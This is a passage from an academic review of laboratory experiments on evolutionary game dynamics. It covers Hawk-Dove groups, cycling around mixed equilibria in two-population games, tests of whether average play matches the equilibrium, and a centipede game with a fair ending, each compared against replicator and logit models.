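Benndorf and colleagues' third reason is meant to explain why most deviations at w = 0 came from the Dove groups. The Hawk group was at least 96 per cent Hawks in every session, while several Dove groups had almost 20 per cent Hawks. They think that some players in the Dove group saw that their group would earn the least and kept fighting in the hope of reversing the roles. Errors alone would produce some of this asymmetry, since near the pure pair a Dove loses only 3 by fighting and a Hawk loses 6 by giving way. The logit rule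 with λ = 0.9 gives 7 per cent Hawks in the Dove group and 1 per cent Doves in the Hawk group. The rule does not readily explain why the groups swapped roles several times in some sessions at w = 0.2.

A simple concern for fairness does not explain the results of Oprea and colleagues. Players who disliked unequal payoffs or wanted to help each other should have played Dove more often than predicted under both matching rules, because two Doves earn 9 each, but there was no excess of Doves. Oprea and colleagues reject risk aversion for the same reason. The shortage of Hawks in the later experiment could reflect either motive, but the payoffs were the same in both experiments, so one would have to explain why the motive appeared in only one laboratory.

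Group size matters more clearly. Friedman found that in groups smaller than six, players were much more willing to give up payoff now to raise the group's earnings, and perhaps their own later. A single player in such a group can influence what others do, while the theory assumes populations so large that no one can. Oprea and colleagues used groups of five or six, which were at this boundary.

### Games whose only equilibrium is mixed

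When the only equilibrium is a centre, the replicator equation predicts endless loops. Bouchez and Friedman describe a game between buyers and sellers in which strategy 1 has an advantage of 1 − 2y₁ in population 1 and 4x₁ − 1 in population 2. The cross-effects have opposite signs. At the equilibrium, 25 per cent of population 1 and 50 per cent of population 2 use strategy 1.

The first session had four runs of ten rounds. In three runs, each player earned the average payoff against the whole other population. The path spiralled outwards in one of these, circled the equilibrium twice at a constant distance in another, and seemed to spiral inwards in the third. In the other run, each player met one random opponent per round, and the path drifted at most weakly towards the equilibrium. The replicator equation would give only a loop at constant distance, but ten rounds are too few to tell a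 spiral from a noisy loop.

Bouchez and Friedman report that play settled in over 98 per cent of second halves, across more than 300 runs of many games, including games with pure equilibria. Under their loose definition, play has settled if the number of players using a strategy differs from its median by less than two on average. A number that swings smoothly by three players either way meets this definition, so a cycle between one and seven players in a group of eight would count as settled. Under their strict definition, which lowers the limit to one player, the figure is just over 70 per cent, and they name two-population games with a single equilibrium among the main exceptions.

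Stephenson gave players a much better chance to cycle. Attackers choose one of two targets, and defenders choose which one to protect. An attacker earns M times the share of defenders at the other target, and a defender earns M times the share of attackers at the same target. Everyone also earns C times the share of their own population that chose the same target. The only equilibrium is an even split in both populations. When C is zero, this is a matching game and the equilibrium is a centre. A positive C makes the own-effects positive, so the equilibrium repels.

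There were six sessions, two for each pair of values. In each session, 20 people in two populations of 10 played eight periods of 40 seconds. They could adjust the probability of each choice continuously with a slider.

| M and C, in dollars per minute | Growth of a small deviation per turn, replicator equation | Observed average distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 and 0 | none | 0.067 |
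| 4.80 and 0.20 | 1.3-fold | 0.071 |
| 2.60 and 2.40 | about 330-fold | 0.226 |

Play circled the equilibrium in the predicted direction in all three versions of the game. Its distance from the equilibrium did not differ significantly between the first two versions, although payoff tests for stability group the second version with the third. Stephenson concludes that models of how play moves over time predict behaviour better than these tests.

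He prefers the logit rule, under which the equilibrium of this game is attracting if the noise η = 1/λ exceeds C/2. This threshold is 0.1 for the second version and 1.2 for the third, and he estimates from the players' switches that η is 0.6. The rule therefore predicts convergence in the second version and a lasting cycle in the third. The replicator equation might also account for the contrast, because a deviation that grows by a third per turn may stay small for 40 seconds.

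The switches are stronger evidence for noise, because players often moved from the strategy that was earning more to the one earning less. No payoff-monotone rule allows this as a general tendency. Some of these switches may not have been mistakes, since a player who expects the cycle to turn may move early. The statistical tests treat each period as a separate observation, although the same 20 people played in all eight periods.

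### Do the averages match the equilibrium?

Stephenson's game is a poor test of whether the average over a loop equals the equilibrium, because its equilibrium is an even split, which people choosing at random would also produce. A good test needs a game whose equilibrium is far from one half.

Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, used two such games. In one of them, a member of population 1 earns 800 if both players choose option 1, 200 if both choose option 2, and nothing otherwise. A member of population 2 earns 200 if the choices differ. At the equilibrium, population 1 splits evenly, although option 1 can pay it four times as much, and only 20 per cent of population 2 choose option 1. Players faced either one random opponent or the average of the other population, made either pure choices or explicit mixtures, and either chose simultaneously every six seconds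 or switched freely. The eight sessions covered every combination of these conditions. Periods lasted 90 seconds against one opponent and 150 seconds against a population.

The equilibrium predicted play fairly well when players met the whole other population, and better than when they met in pairs. However, Zhao (2021) reports in *Essays on Bimatrix Games in the Laboratory* that in many conditions an even split in both populations predicted play better than any equilibrium mixture. In a control game with a pure equilibrium, that equilibrium was the best prediction.

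This is partly because two players each make a pure choice in every round. If both always switch to the best response to the last round, they cycle through the four pairs of choices and spend equal time at each, whatever the sizes of the payoffs, so their average play is an even split. With many players, the shares making each choice can take intermediate values, and the time spent at each value depends on the payoffs, so average play is more likely to be close to the equilibrium.

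Earlier results that Zhao reviews also suggest that average behaviour does not respond to changes in payoffs as equilibrium predicts. Jack Ochs found that when he changed the payoffs of matching games, neither the equilibrium nor a cautious strategy that maximises the worst expected payoff predicted how average play would change. A one-parameter model of noisy responses also failed to predict such changes, though adding a parameter for risk aversion helped.

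The average shares may also hide a pattern in which strategies meet. Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the Empirical Relevance of Correlated Equilibrium*, studied a game resembling matching pennies or rock-paper-scissors. Average play was close to a correlated equilibrium in which players earned more than at the only Nash equilibrium. In the two-strategy loops described earlier, by contrast, the average frequency of each kind of encounter and the average payoffs are the same as at the Nash equilibrium. The 2022 simulations of other adaptive rules reproduced much of the players' behavior.

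### Taking turns and a fair end

Fairness and noise are competing explanations for the same behaviour in the ultimatum game. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) combines them in a study of the centipede game. Two players take turns for up to six steps while the sum to be divided grows. At each step, the player whose turn it is can take the larger share, which ends the game, or pass. If nobody takes, both players get nothing in one version (164 participants) and split the sum equally in the other (162 participants). In both versions, the subgame-perfect equilibrium is to take at the first step.

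Without the fair end, games stopped most often at the second and third steps, and the chance that a player would take rose by about 12 percentage points per step. With the fair end, the chance of taking stayed at about 20 per cent, and many games reached the equal split. In this version, the share of games that stopped immediately fell from 30 per cent in the first of the two rounds to 15 per cent in the second, so this group moved away from the subgame-perfect equilibrium with experience.

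To explain the results, Saponara and colleagues used a replicator equation with separate roles for the two players. Of its five types of player, three take with a constant low, medium or high probability, and for the other two the probability rises or falls over the game. A type's payoff is its own earnings plus δ times the other player's. The best fit has similar noise in both versions, but δ is 0.1 without the fair end and 0.4 with it.

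This difference makes the fitted concern for others hard to interpret. If the two groups of participants were alike on average, they should care about others equally, whatever happens after the sixth step. A separate task measured how much weight each participant gave to another person's payoff. Those who did not take at the first opportunity tended to give it more weight, but in the version with the fair end, more of them cared only about their own earnings. Some may have passed because they expected others to pass, which would appear in the model only as a larger δ.

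In the Hawk-Dove experiments, Oprea and colleagues and Benndorf and colleagues derived predictions from the replicator equation before collecting their data, then observed how the populations changed. Saponara and colleagues instead chose the noise and δ so that the equation's end state would match the observed outcomes. Two rounds are too few to test whether people follow the equation's path to that state.
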